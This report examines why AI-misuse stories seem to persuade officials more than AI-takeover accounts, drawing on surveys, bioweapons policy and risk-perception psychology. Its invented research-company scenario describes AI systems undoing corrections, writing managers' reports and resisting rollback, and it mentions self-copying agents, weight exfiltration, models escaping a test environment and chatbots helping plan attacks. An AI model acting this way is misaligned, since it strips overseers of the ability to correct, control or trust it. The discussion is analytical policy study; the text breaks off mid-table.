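# Risk perception and why stories of AI misuse persuade officials more readily than accounts of AI takeover

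## What are AI misuse and AI takeover, and what does psychology claim to explain?

Risk perception is the field of psychology that studies how people judge dangers, and why a hazard can feel far more or less serious than the harm it does. Its ideas have become popular among people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because they seem to explain a pattern in politics. On this view, officials (legislators, their staff, ministers, regulators and civil servants) respond much more readily to a story in which a person uses AI to do harm than to an account of AI systems escaping human control.

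Some observers report this pattern. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) says policymakers are "inclined to dismiss" warnings about humanity losing control to AI, a tendency the commentary welcomes. But The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (September 2026) reports nearly the opposite, that biological misuse had drawn less attention as a threat to human existence than AI agents that fail to follow human intentions. Both are journalists' or commentators' impressions, and the second concerns attention in general. Testing the claim on officials requires some agreement about what people are comparing, followed by surveys and experiments.

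### The terms

*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system, as when a hacker gets a chatbot to help attack a power company's computers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, adds that the user must be acting against the developer's wishes. This report uses the wider definition because the narrower one would leave out a developer who builds a system to hurt people.

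*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Throughout training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour, so the researchers could not tell which the agent had learned until they moved the coin.

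*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to rented servers that its operator does not know about, and the copies keep running after the operator shuts down the original. Whether this counts depends on the definition, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement among those in use. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the test is only whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader, including any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its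 designers or operators, which could cover many ordinary software faults. The concept is also broad in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), where people can lose control by degrees, and to AI systems far short of superintelligence. Two officials who both say they worry about loss of control may therefore mean very different things.

*AI takeover* is the extreme form, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity. For example, AI systems might run the economy and the armed forces, with no election, court or strike able to change what they do. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, reserves the word for cases where AI systems actively seize power. This excludes a dictator who uses AI to subdue everyone else. It also excludes the slow drift that *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes, in which people hand over one function after another until they have no influence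 left, without any system seizing power. The power must also be lasting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way of regaining it.

A *threat model* is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and to whom. One complete threat model is that a criminal gang uses a chatbot to write letters that appear to come from a bank, and pensioners send the gang their savings. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for US policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends asking anyone who proposes a policy whether the relevant actor is a human, a human working with AI, or an AI system alone, and whether the worry is an accident, misuse or loss of control. The answers tend to be vague for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat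 models among the main gaps in the evidence.

These terms overlap. Misuse and misalignment are causes of harm, while loss of control and takeover are outcomes that either cause could lead to. Someone might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. When people say that misuse persuades officials better than takeover does, they nearly always leave out such mixed cases and compare a malicious person using an obedient AI system with a misaligned system that no malicious person is helping.

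### Two invented stories

In the first story, an extremist group called the Harrow Front has a manifesto, a leader and a record of threats. Next spring, four of its members, none of them scientists, use a commercial chatbot to plan the release of a disease in a railway station. The chatbot answers questions they would otherwise have had to ask an expert, who might have called the police, and the attack kills several hundred commuters.

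In the second story, an AI company hands more of its research over to AI systems each year. The systems write the code, run the experiments and train their own successors. At some point they acquire the aim of keeping their projects growing, which nobody chose. Engineers notice odd results and correct them, but each correction lasts less time than the one before, because the systems that train the next generation undo it. The same systems write the reports that managers read. When the company finally tries to go back to an older version, it finds that the newer ones run its data centres, as well as those of its customers and several governments, and that it cannot remove them. Over the following decade, the systems take over the remaining important decisions.

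The second story is a takeover in Bales's sense because the systems undo attempts to correct them, although it happens slowly. Its central step comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that human oversight no longer offers much assurance once AI systems surpass people's ability to notice or understand bad behaviour, and that a misaligned system could behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards.

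| | The Harrow Front | The research company |
|---|---|---|
| Human culprit | A group with a name and a motive | Nobody intends the harm |
| Precedent | Extremists have used chatbots in planning attacks | None for the whole sequence |
| Steps | Few | Many, some of them dependent on future technology |
| Date | One day next spring | Spread over years, with no clear moment of loss |
| Victims | Several hundred commuters | Everyone, and nobody in particular |
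| Remedy | Safeguards on chatbots, checks on customers, police work | Limits on AI development, technical methods still in dispute |

The row on precedent is less one-sided than it looks. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The count covers plots in general, so it provides a precedent for the extremists and the chatbot but little evidence about the disease. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that, in a test with no real attacker, US federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid.

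The closest precedent for the biological part is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the AI company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of its seven areas of harm. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the five biological cases concerned research that could aid the development of weapons. The people involved were researchers, unlike the four amateurs with a manifesto in the Harrow Front story. An honest briefer would have to say that every piece of that story has some precedent but the whole has none. Believers in the second story describe theirs in roughly the same way, though they have fewer and weaker pieces to point to.

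The victims also vary more than the table suggests. According to an account on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, members of the US Congress attended a demonstration that was mostly about how bad actors could use AI tools to help carry out acts of terror. One of the examples was bombing the US Capitol, so the victims in that version of the misuse story include the lawmakers themselves.

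The remedies can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human aims plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to cause great harm. Choosing the first story's remedies over the second's therefore affects both dangers.

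Suppose that a hundred officials hear both stories and rate the first as 30 points more worrying on a scale from 0 to 100. This tells us very little about the cause, because the stories differ in six ways at once. Even if the six effects simply add up, we have one equation with six unknowns, so the presence of a culprit might account for all 30 points or for none of them. If each feature can take two values, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible stories, and the officials have heard only two, the Harrow Front's and the research company's, which differ on every feature.

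A proper test changes one feature and keeps the others the same. For example, a misaligned system might carry out the attack on the railway station without the Harrow Front, or a resentful engineer might plant the unwanted aim in the company's research systems. Some of the 64 versions are hard to write, though, because changing one feature can change others. Without a culprit, the police have nobody to arrest, so the remedy changes as well.

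Real events sometimes help separate the effect of a human culprit from the effect of a precedent. The New York Times attributed the lesser attention to biological misuse partly to a shortage of examples from outside research settings. Biological misuse has a human culprit but had little precedent, so attention seems to have depended more on the precedent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This is the opposite sort of case, a concrete event with no human attacker.

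### What it means to persuade an official

Persuading an official can mean at least three things. The official may come to believe that a danger is possible, rank it above other dangers, or act on it by voting, spending money or writing a rule. Evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence for another.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, reports that one in three of the lawmakers it briefed agreed to support a statement that acknowledged a risk of human extinction from AI and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group beforehand that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. This is decent evidence that lawmakers can come to believe accounts of takeover, though these lawmakers were willing to take the meeting and signing required little of them. It doesn't show how they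 rank takeover against other concerns. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, a reply to a reader notes that Britain's Labour government was concentrating on economic growth and public services, and that loss of control was not central to its message.

Officials' actions can also differ from how they rank dangers. California has enacted a law, Senate Bill 53, that includes loss of control among the incidents that leading AI developers must identify and report, as Stix and colleagues note. Loss of control need not have been any legislator's chief worry, because the law covers several dangers and a vote for it doesn't show which one mattered most. An official may also believe in a danger, rank it first and still do nothing because no remedy seems likely to work.

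### Heuristics, biases and the proposed explanations

Most of the psychological explanations involve a *heuristic*, a mental shortcut that is often useful but sometimes misleads. For example, a civil servant who receives fifty warnings a week might read only those that mention a past case. This rule saves a lot of time and is usually right, because most of the discarded warnings would have come to nothing. But it fails for new dangers, which have no past cases.

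A *bias* is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgement. Errors that scatter in every direction are noise. If the standard is the expected number of deaths, an official needs a probability for AI takeover, and experts disagree greatly about that probability. Other standards require only consistency. An official who rates a danger as more likely because a briefing names the culprit, when the name adds no information, has made a mistake whatever the true odds are. Evidence that officials use a shortcut is therefore not enough to show that they are biased.

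The explanations on offer are these:

- People judge a hazard by how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening it seems (*dread risk*) and by how new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood it seems (*unknown risk*), and misuse and takeover differ on these scales.
- People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the *availability heuristic*), and misuse supplies more examples.
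- Harm seems worse, and more urgent, when there is an *identifiable culprit*, a specific person or group to blame.
- Takeover sounds like science fiction, and people reject claims that sound bizarre without weighing the evidence for them (the *absurdity heuristic*).
- Takeover feels far away in time, space, social relation or likelihood (*psychological distance*), and people care less about what feels far away.
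- Officials doubt that takeover is a real danger because they dislike what they would have to do about it (*solution aversion*).
- Officials have compared the evidence for the two dangers and find the case for misuse stronger, in which case their preference needs no special psychology at all.

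## Do officials worry more about misuse than about losing control of AI?

The best evidence comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 people who work on US national security. The survey had more than 70 questions and ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. When respondents ranked the three greatest threats AI poses to US national security, 72% included adversarial misuse, far more than chose any other threat. But they also gave high odds that AI will operate outside human control within ten years.

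### Who answered

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, invited 350 people through its professional networks and referrals from earlier participants. It offered $150 for a questionnaire designed to take 30 to 50 minutes. Of the 111 people who took part, 16 answered in an interview instead. Most participants (87%) worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior staff of the National Security Council.

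Only about 16 of the respondents with government experience (17%) had served in Congress or an agency that supports it. Many more had served in the Defense Department, the State Department or the White House. The survey's evidence about "officials" is therefore mainly about the executive branch.

The think tank used a convenience sample, meaning that it took the people it could reach without trying to make the sample representative. The participants already knew a lot about AI, and 85% worked on its risks and opportunities in their jobs, unlike a typical member of Congress. This is a serious limitation here because the claim that misuse persuades better than takeover is largely about busy people who have given AI little thought.

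The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the work. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, lists a catastrophic loss of control among the subjects to be studied. The funder would presumably have preferred loss of control to rank first, so the funding is no reason to doubt that misuse did. The funding is some reason to treat the forecasts with care, because people who find talk of superintelligence silly may have been less willing to spend 50 minutes answering questions about it.

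### The ranking

Automated disinformation ranked second, after adversarial misuse, with 51% of respondents putting it in their top three. Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" tied for third at 39%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, also reports that 6% chose AI's ability to infer sensitive information.

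None of these five options is called "loss of control". If the list included such an option, it scored below 39%, because no other option reached the tie for third place. Each respondent made three choices, so the shares of all the options add up to 300 percentage points, and these five account for 207. Since each remaining option scored below 39%, the other 93 points must have gone to at least three of them, and loss of control could have been one.

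The closest comparison between the two stories is therefore 72% for misuse against 39% for ceding agency. The wording of the question probably widened that gap. The misuse option gave examples, AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, while the other option was abstract. The examples may have brought vivid cases to mind. They also made the option broad, since someone who worried only about engineered diseases and someone who worried only about hackers could both choose it. A fairer alternative would have been something like "loss of control, e.g. AI agents that copy themselves to outside servers or switch off their own monitoring".

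The option about ceding agency is also a poor measure of concern about AI takeover, because a respondent who feared that AI systems would seize power had no obvious reason to pick it. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have led more people to choose those near the top. The question also asked about threats to *national security*, a phrase that naturally suggests enemies to people who have spent their careers studying them.

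But the list's design probably doesn't explain the whole result. Automated disinformation is usually misuse too, since someone has to want to mislead the public, and weaknesses in AI systems matter largely because attackers exploit them. So three of the four leading answers involve hostile people. Misuse would probably still come first on a better-designed list, though by a smaller margin.

The order changed when the questions became more specific.

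| What respondents ranked | Who answered | Most often in the top three | Does it need a hostile person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats from AI to US national security | Everyone | Adversarial misuse (72%) | Yes |
| Concerns about AI in the military | Everyone | Decisions too fast for human commanders (62%) | No |
| AI risks to nuclear weapons systems | 42 people, mostly defence and weapons experts | Faulty AI warnings or advice, and over-reliance on AI under time pressure (62% each) | No |
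| Challenges from AI-driven cyber threats | 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts | Attacks faster than defenders can respond (70%) | Yes |

Respondents ranked weapons that kill without human authorisation second among their concerns about military AI, and an adversary's AI eroding America's technological lead third. In their written answers about nuclear weapons, they most feared an accidental war started by a false warning or a misread signal, and worried less about a deliberate strike.

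These dangers are not AI takeover. If an officer approves a missile launch because the software shows an incoming attack and leaves forty seconds to decide, human control has failed in a practical sense, but the software has no aims of its own and gains no power. Still, the answers are some evidence against the idea that officials need a culprit before they take a danger seriously. The questions were partly about America's own use of AI, which made enemies less prominent, but the military list included several threats from adversaries, and respondents ranked a danger that involved no adversary above those threats. Nuclear false alarms have a long history, so these answers fit the view that officials respond to precedent at least as well as the view that they respond to culprits.

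### The forecasts

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Of those who answered, 87% said at least 10%. The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. In its press release, the think tank misreported the median as meaning that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. The median would also be 33% if every respondent had given that probability, in which case none of them would have expected it.

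The exact meaning of "outside human control" matters a great deal. The press release describes a situation with no way of regaining control, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the forecast simply as AI operating outside human control. An AI agent that ignored its instructions for an afternoon before someone shut it down might satisfy the looser wording, and some of the people who gave 75% may have had that kind of temporary loss of control in mind.

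Even on the stricter reading, someone can consistently give high odds to loss of control and rank misuse first, because a person who thinks both dangers are grave still has to put one below the other. Also, if 72% chose misuse and 39% chose ceding agency, at least 11% must have chosen both.

The size of the harm matters as well as its probability. Most respondents put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at under 10%, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. A respondent might give a 33% chance to AI operating outside human control within ten years and a 2% chance to such a catastrophe. This person must believe that loss of control would lead to the catastrophe at most about 6% of the time (2/33), even if nothing else could cause it. They think AI may well escape human control but that people would most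 likely survive and perhaps recover, so they could reasonably worry more about misuse, such as a terrorist attack with a virus.

The survey's most quoted finding is that 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept, with 45% putting it in a higher range than their limit and 16% in the same range. These percentages cover only the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk they expected and the risk they would accept. Many respondents did not, and 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit. The 61% therefore represents about 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone surveyed.

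The result does not measure fear of takeover either. The published question was about a catastrophe caused by AI, and a respondent could easily have counted an epidemic that terrorists had planned with a chatbot. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that Tkeshelashvili nevertheless described the result at the launch event as being about the risk of humans losing control over AI.

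The written answers support the claimed pattern more directly. A small but insistent group of respondents said that their colleagues underrate misalignment and loss of control. Their view carries some weight because they work with the people they are describing. But they chose to raise the subject, and people who raise a subject tend to think it is neglected.

The officials seem to have been more convinced than the scientists that AI raises the risk of biological weapons. Only 25 people, mostly weapons experts, answered this part of the survey. Of these, 33% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, and another 37% thought that it would within two or three years. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University who contributed to the survey, said at the launch that this was more agreement than she usually met among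 people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The difference might mean that security officials find the misuse story especially persuasive, or that they know more about attackers.

All of these answers came in before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, six days after the survey closed.

### Other officials

There is much less evidence about elected officials. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. These officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Misinformation can be misuse, but their other worries had little to do with stories of misuse or takeover. The results are dated, but they suggest that an official who finds the misuse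 story more persuasive than the takeover story may care more about jobs or privacy than about either.

Surveys that ask national legislators to rank the two dangers are hard to find in any country. ControlAI's briefings, for instance, produced signatures but no ranking. Stix and colleagues note that loss of control has drawn more attention from policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic, and laws like California's suggest that officials can at least take the idea seriously.

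### The bioweapons story, from testimony to policy

Another way to test the claim is to trace one misuse story's effect on government. The obvious choice is the story that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, because officials have heard it repeatedly since 2023 and there are specific measures to look for.

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or with a search engine. He said AI systems could already supply some of this knowledge, though with many errors. If progress continued and nobody put safeguards in place, he said, they might supply the rest within two to three years and allow many more people to carry out a large attack. At the same hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, witnesses of similar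 standing, warned about losing control of AI.

Both concerns appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI three months later. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, and its definition of such models listed three dangers: making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological and similar weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. But it also included a safeguard specific to biology. Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch will normally buy pieces of its genetic material from a company, which can check both the sequence and the customer. The order told the White House's science office to write standards for this screening, and told agencies to require recipients of federal funding for biological research to use suppliers that follow them.

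President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration kept the screening policy. In May, Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the standards, and in July the administration's AI Action Plan again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen customers' orders. The same plan proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. Policy had therefore gone further on misuse, which had a purchasing rule, than on loss of control, which had a research programme.

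This does not show that the bioweapons story was more persuasive. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the momentum behind screening to unusual agreement between the parties on national security, industry support for making the requirements law, and several biosecurity incidents. Suppliers had also been screening orders voluntarily before any of this. The AI story gave officials a new reason to adopt an existing remedy that had a modest cost and did not require them to agree about the goals of future AI systems. Someone arguing for measures against takeover has to ask for much more, such as limits on how fast companies may develop AI.

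Congress was slow to act even on the popular story of misuse. In December 2025, Pannu (2025) was still asking Congress, in testimony to a House subcommittee, to pass a law on gene synthesis. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI made much the same request in an open letter. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, published it, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI*. The signatories wanted Congress to make screening compulsory for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, and to require them to keep records of their orders (Fortune, 2026). By then, nearly three years had passed since Amodei's testimony, about as long as he had given for the danger to arrive.

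The letter, as The Decoder quotes it, called this "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds." The agreement is less surprising given that the heads of the AI companies were asking Congress to regulate companies that sell DNA. Warnings about takeover usually come with a request to regulate the AI companies themselves.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bill, would require sellers to screen customers as well as orders, according to *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026). Experts also had many other ideas. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), published in August, has a fifteen-page appendix of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

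### Bill Gates's letter

In January 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that a non-government group using open source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic, Fortune (2026) reports. His August essay warned of both unprecedented cyber and biological risks and systems that people would struggle to control, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

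On 4 December, Gates proposed seven steps for the incoming Congress's first 100 days in *My open letter to Congress about AI*. Most of them have little to do with AI misuse or takeover. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, lists the steps as using AI in Congress's own work, improving public services, coordinating federal policy, preparing for job losses, regulating powerful models, protecting children, and investing in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

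When Gates's letter discusses security, it emphasizes misuse. Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*, quotes a passage on how the abilities that make AI useful for software and biology also help "bad actors". Gates cited the five biological cases Anthropic published in September and ARTEX, an AI tool that searches computer systems for weaknesses and has been linked to a hack of South Korean banks. His proposals include an early warning system for biological and cyber attacks.

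Faisal adds that the warning is not about machines turning against humanity, which probably oversimplifies the letter. Near the beginning, Gates tells members of Congress that AI will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks, with no limit to how much better it can become, and that researchers are improving models' ability to improve themselves. These are two of the main premises of the takeover story. Fried (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* that Gates also wants companies to share safety evaluations with the government before they release their most advanced models, and regulators to have the power to enforce restrictions. Both measures could help against a misaligned model as well as against a terrorist.

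The new Congress does not sit until January, so nobody knows yet whether the letter will persuade anyone. For now it is better evidence of what advocates choose to tell officials. If officials hear about bioweapons from company heads, biosecurity experts and one of the world's most famous businessmen, and hear about takeover less often, they could do more about bioweapons even if they found the two stories equally convincing. Advocates may also choose the bioweapons story because they believe it works better. We therefore can't tell from laws and letters alone how much officials are responding to a story's appeal and how much to the number of times they have heard it.

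### The missing experiment

Randomly assigning officials to hear a story about misuse or one about takeover would solve this problem. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is a 2023 field experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, and both kinds drew about the same engagement. The experiment did not compare a story about a malicious person with one about a misaligned system.

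A moderately sized experiment would be enough. Suppose officials rate how worrying a story is from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Researchers would need about 100 officials in each group, or nearly twice as many as took part in the national security survey, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the culprit and the precedent separately would take more groups and more officials.

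It is fairly likely that US national security officials rank misuse above loss of control when asked about threats in general, but the evidence is one unrepresentative survey with unevenly worded questions. There is hardly any direct evidence on how legislators rank the two. The claim that officials respond more readily to misuse stories because of the kind of story they are is still an untested guess.

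## Which features make a danger feel serious?

In the best-known studies of risk perception, people judged a technology riskier the more they dreaded it and the more likely they thought its accidents were to be fatal. Applied in the obvious way, these findings predict that AI takeover should alarm people more than misuse does, which is the opposite of how officials respond.

### Thirty hazards and nine scales

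The research began as a response to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who tried in 1969 to infer from historical data how much danger society accepts for a given benefit. Starr concluded that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. Starr's method assumes that society has already found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein instead asked people for their opinions in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), and this approach became known as the psychometric paradigm.

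*Rating the Risks*, by the same three psychologists, applies it to students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business and professional group called the Active Club, and experts. The procedure goes like this:

1. Participants put thirty activities and technologies in order, from least to most risky. They give the least risky a score of 10 and score the others against it, so that 200 means twenty times as risky.
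2. They rate every hazard on nine seven-point scales. These cover whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, whether the people exposed know about the risk, whether science understands it, whether people can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether they can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.
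3. The researchers average the ratings across participants, which leaves a table of thirty hazards and nine average scores.
4. They look for scales that rise and fall together. Hazards that people run voluntarily, for example, also tend to seem controllable and well known. A *factor analysis* replaces such overlapping scales with a few combined scores, called factors.
5. They check how well a hazard's position on the factors predicts its riskiness score from the first step.

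Two factors, dread risk and unknown risk, were enough to summarise the nine scales, and they looked the same in all four groups. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that later studies with more hazards and up to 18 scales produced much the same pair, sometimes with a third factor for the number of people exposed. Radioactive waste and genetic engineering score high on both dread and unknown risk, while bicycles score low on both. Nerve gas is dreaded but well understood, and microwave ovens in the early 1980s were poorly understood but not dreaded.

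The simplest version of the theory treats perceived risk as a weighted sum:

*R = a + b₁D + b₂U*

Here *R* is the average perceived risk of a hazard, *D* and *U* are its scores for dread risk and unknown risk, and researchers estimate *a*, *b₁* and *b₂* from the data. For lay people, dread risk, weighted by *b₁*, contributes much more to perceived risk than unknown risk does.

The separate scales give similar results. Across the thirty hazards, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.71 with how fatal a mishap would be and 0.68 with dread, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.30 for killing many people at once and 0.24 for each of the two scales about knowledge. For newness, control, delay and voluntariness, it was between -0.1 and 0.1. These data therefore give little support to the common claim that people fear whatever is new and out of their control,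 at least when each feature is considered alone.

### Nuclear power and the demand for regulation

The groups disagreed most famously about nuclear power. The table gives the rank of five of the thirty hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

| | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
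| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

People rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of nearly every scale. They saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more voluntary, more familiar and much less dreadful, and ranked them far lower in risk.

The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths per year, because their scores closely followed estimates of annual deaths. Their scores had no relationship with any of the nine scales. Lay people could also estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, so ignorance of the death toll explains only part of the disagreement. They also considered other things, including what might happen in a very bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year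 were disastrous, and over 25% expected at least 100,000.

An official American study had estimated that the worst credible nuclear accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the chance of it happening in a given year was about one in two million. The experts' estimate had problems too, so this may not be simply a public error. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes a later review for the US nuclear regulator, whose reviewers were certain that the study had understated its own uncertainty but could not say by how much.

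Slovic and colleagues also found that the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the more lay people wanted its risk reduced and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Across the thirty hazards, perceived risk and the desire to reduce it had a correlation of 0.81. If officials think as these lay people did, they should want stricter regulation of whichever AI danger they dread more.

### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

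In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and researchers expected few if any later deaths from cancer. But the accident led to stricter regulation, higher building costs and less use of reactors around the world. Some analysts had proposed measuring the social cost of an accident as *N* raised to a power *α*, where *N* is the number of deaths and an *α* above 1 makes one large accident count for more than many small ones. No value of *α* can account for the effects of Three Mile Island, because a cost based only on deaths is close to zero when almost nobody dies.

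Slovic and his colleagues suggested that people treat an accident as information. An accident has high *signal value* if it suggests that a danger is greater or less well understood than people had thought. For example, a resident might be 95% sure that a nearby reactor is a good design, which would have one serious accident in a thousand years, and think there is a 5% chance that it is a bad design, which would have one every ten years. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability of a bad design rises to about 84%, even if nobody is hurt. The same resident would learn almost nothing from a bus skidding on ice, because people already know roughly how often buses crash.

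To test this idea, the researchers asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Some were deadly but uninformative, like a meteorite hitting a stadium and killing 4,000 people. Others killed few people but suggested that worse could follow, like a mysterious illness killing ten workers in a genetic engineering laboratory. The women's ratings of the suffering an accident caused depended on the number of deaths. Their ratings of how much it would worry them, and how much effort should go into preventing another, depended on how informative it was and were unrelated to the number of deaths.

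In a second study, 78 students rated thirty hazards on how strong a warning an accident with one or two deaths would be. These ratings correlated 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. (The factors are nearly independent, so the squared correlations add up: 0.58² + 0.71² ≈ 0.92².) Unknown risk therefore matters more for reactions to an accident than for ordinary judgements of riskiness. These were small groups reacting to imaginary accidents, but Three Mile Island fits the pattern well.

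This matters for AI because few people know what a normal rate of AI accidents would be. An incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, in which models escaped their developer's test environment, has the features that should make it a strong warning whatever damage it does. By the same reasoning, officials would learn much more from the Harrow Front's attack about chatbots than about extremists.

### Why risky things seem useless

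People often judge that a risky technology has few benefits and that a useful one has few risks, a pattern Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic described in 1994. The usual explanation is the *affect heuristic*, in which people base both judgements on a general good or bad feeling about the technology. The best evidence is an experiment that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues published in 2000. Participants who were told that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits then tended to judge its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks.

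The pattern also appears in opinions about AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Statements with higher average risk ratings tended to have lower average benefit ratings (a correlation of −0.52). Gabbiadini (2024) similarly found a negative relationship between the social risk and the social value that people see in AI. Some of this can be explained without a heuristic, since one of the German statements was that AI destroys humanity, which would be risky and have no benefit. Better evidence for a heuristic is that people who saw more risk in AI overall also saw less benefit in it (−0.64), though this could also come from honest disagreement about the technology.

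Perceived risk and perceived benefit aren't always inversely related. In the early psychometric studies, they had little systematic connection across hazards, and some people readily described an activity as both very dangerous and very useful. Where the affect heuristic does operate, an official who expects AI to revive the economy would probably play down both misuse and takeover. This is only a guess, but the official may play down misuse less, because they can feel bad about the terrorists and still feel good about AI, whereas in a takeover story there is nothing but AI to feel bad about.

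### The two stories on the nine scales

The table shows ratings for the story of the Harrow Front and the story of the research company on the nine scales. The ratings are illustrative and don't come from a survey. They run from 1 to 7, and on every scale a higher number means more dread or more of the unknown.

| Scale | Factor | The Harrow Front | The research company |
|---|---|---|---|
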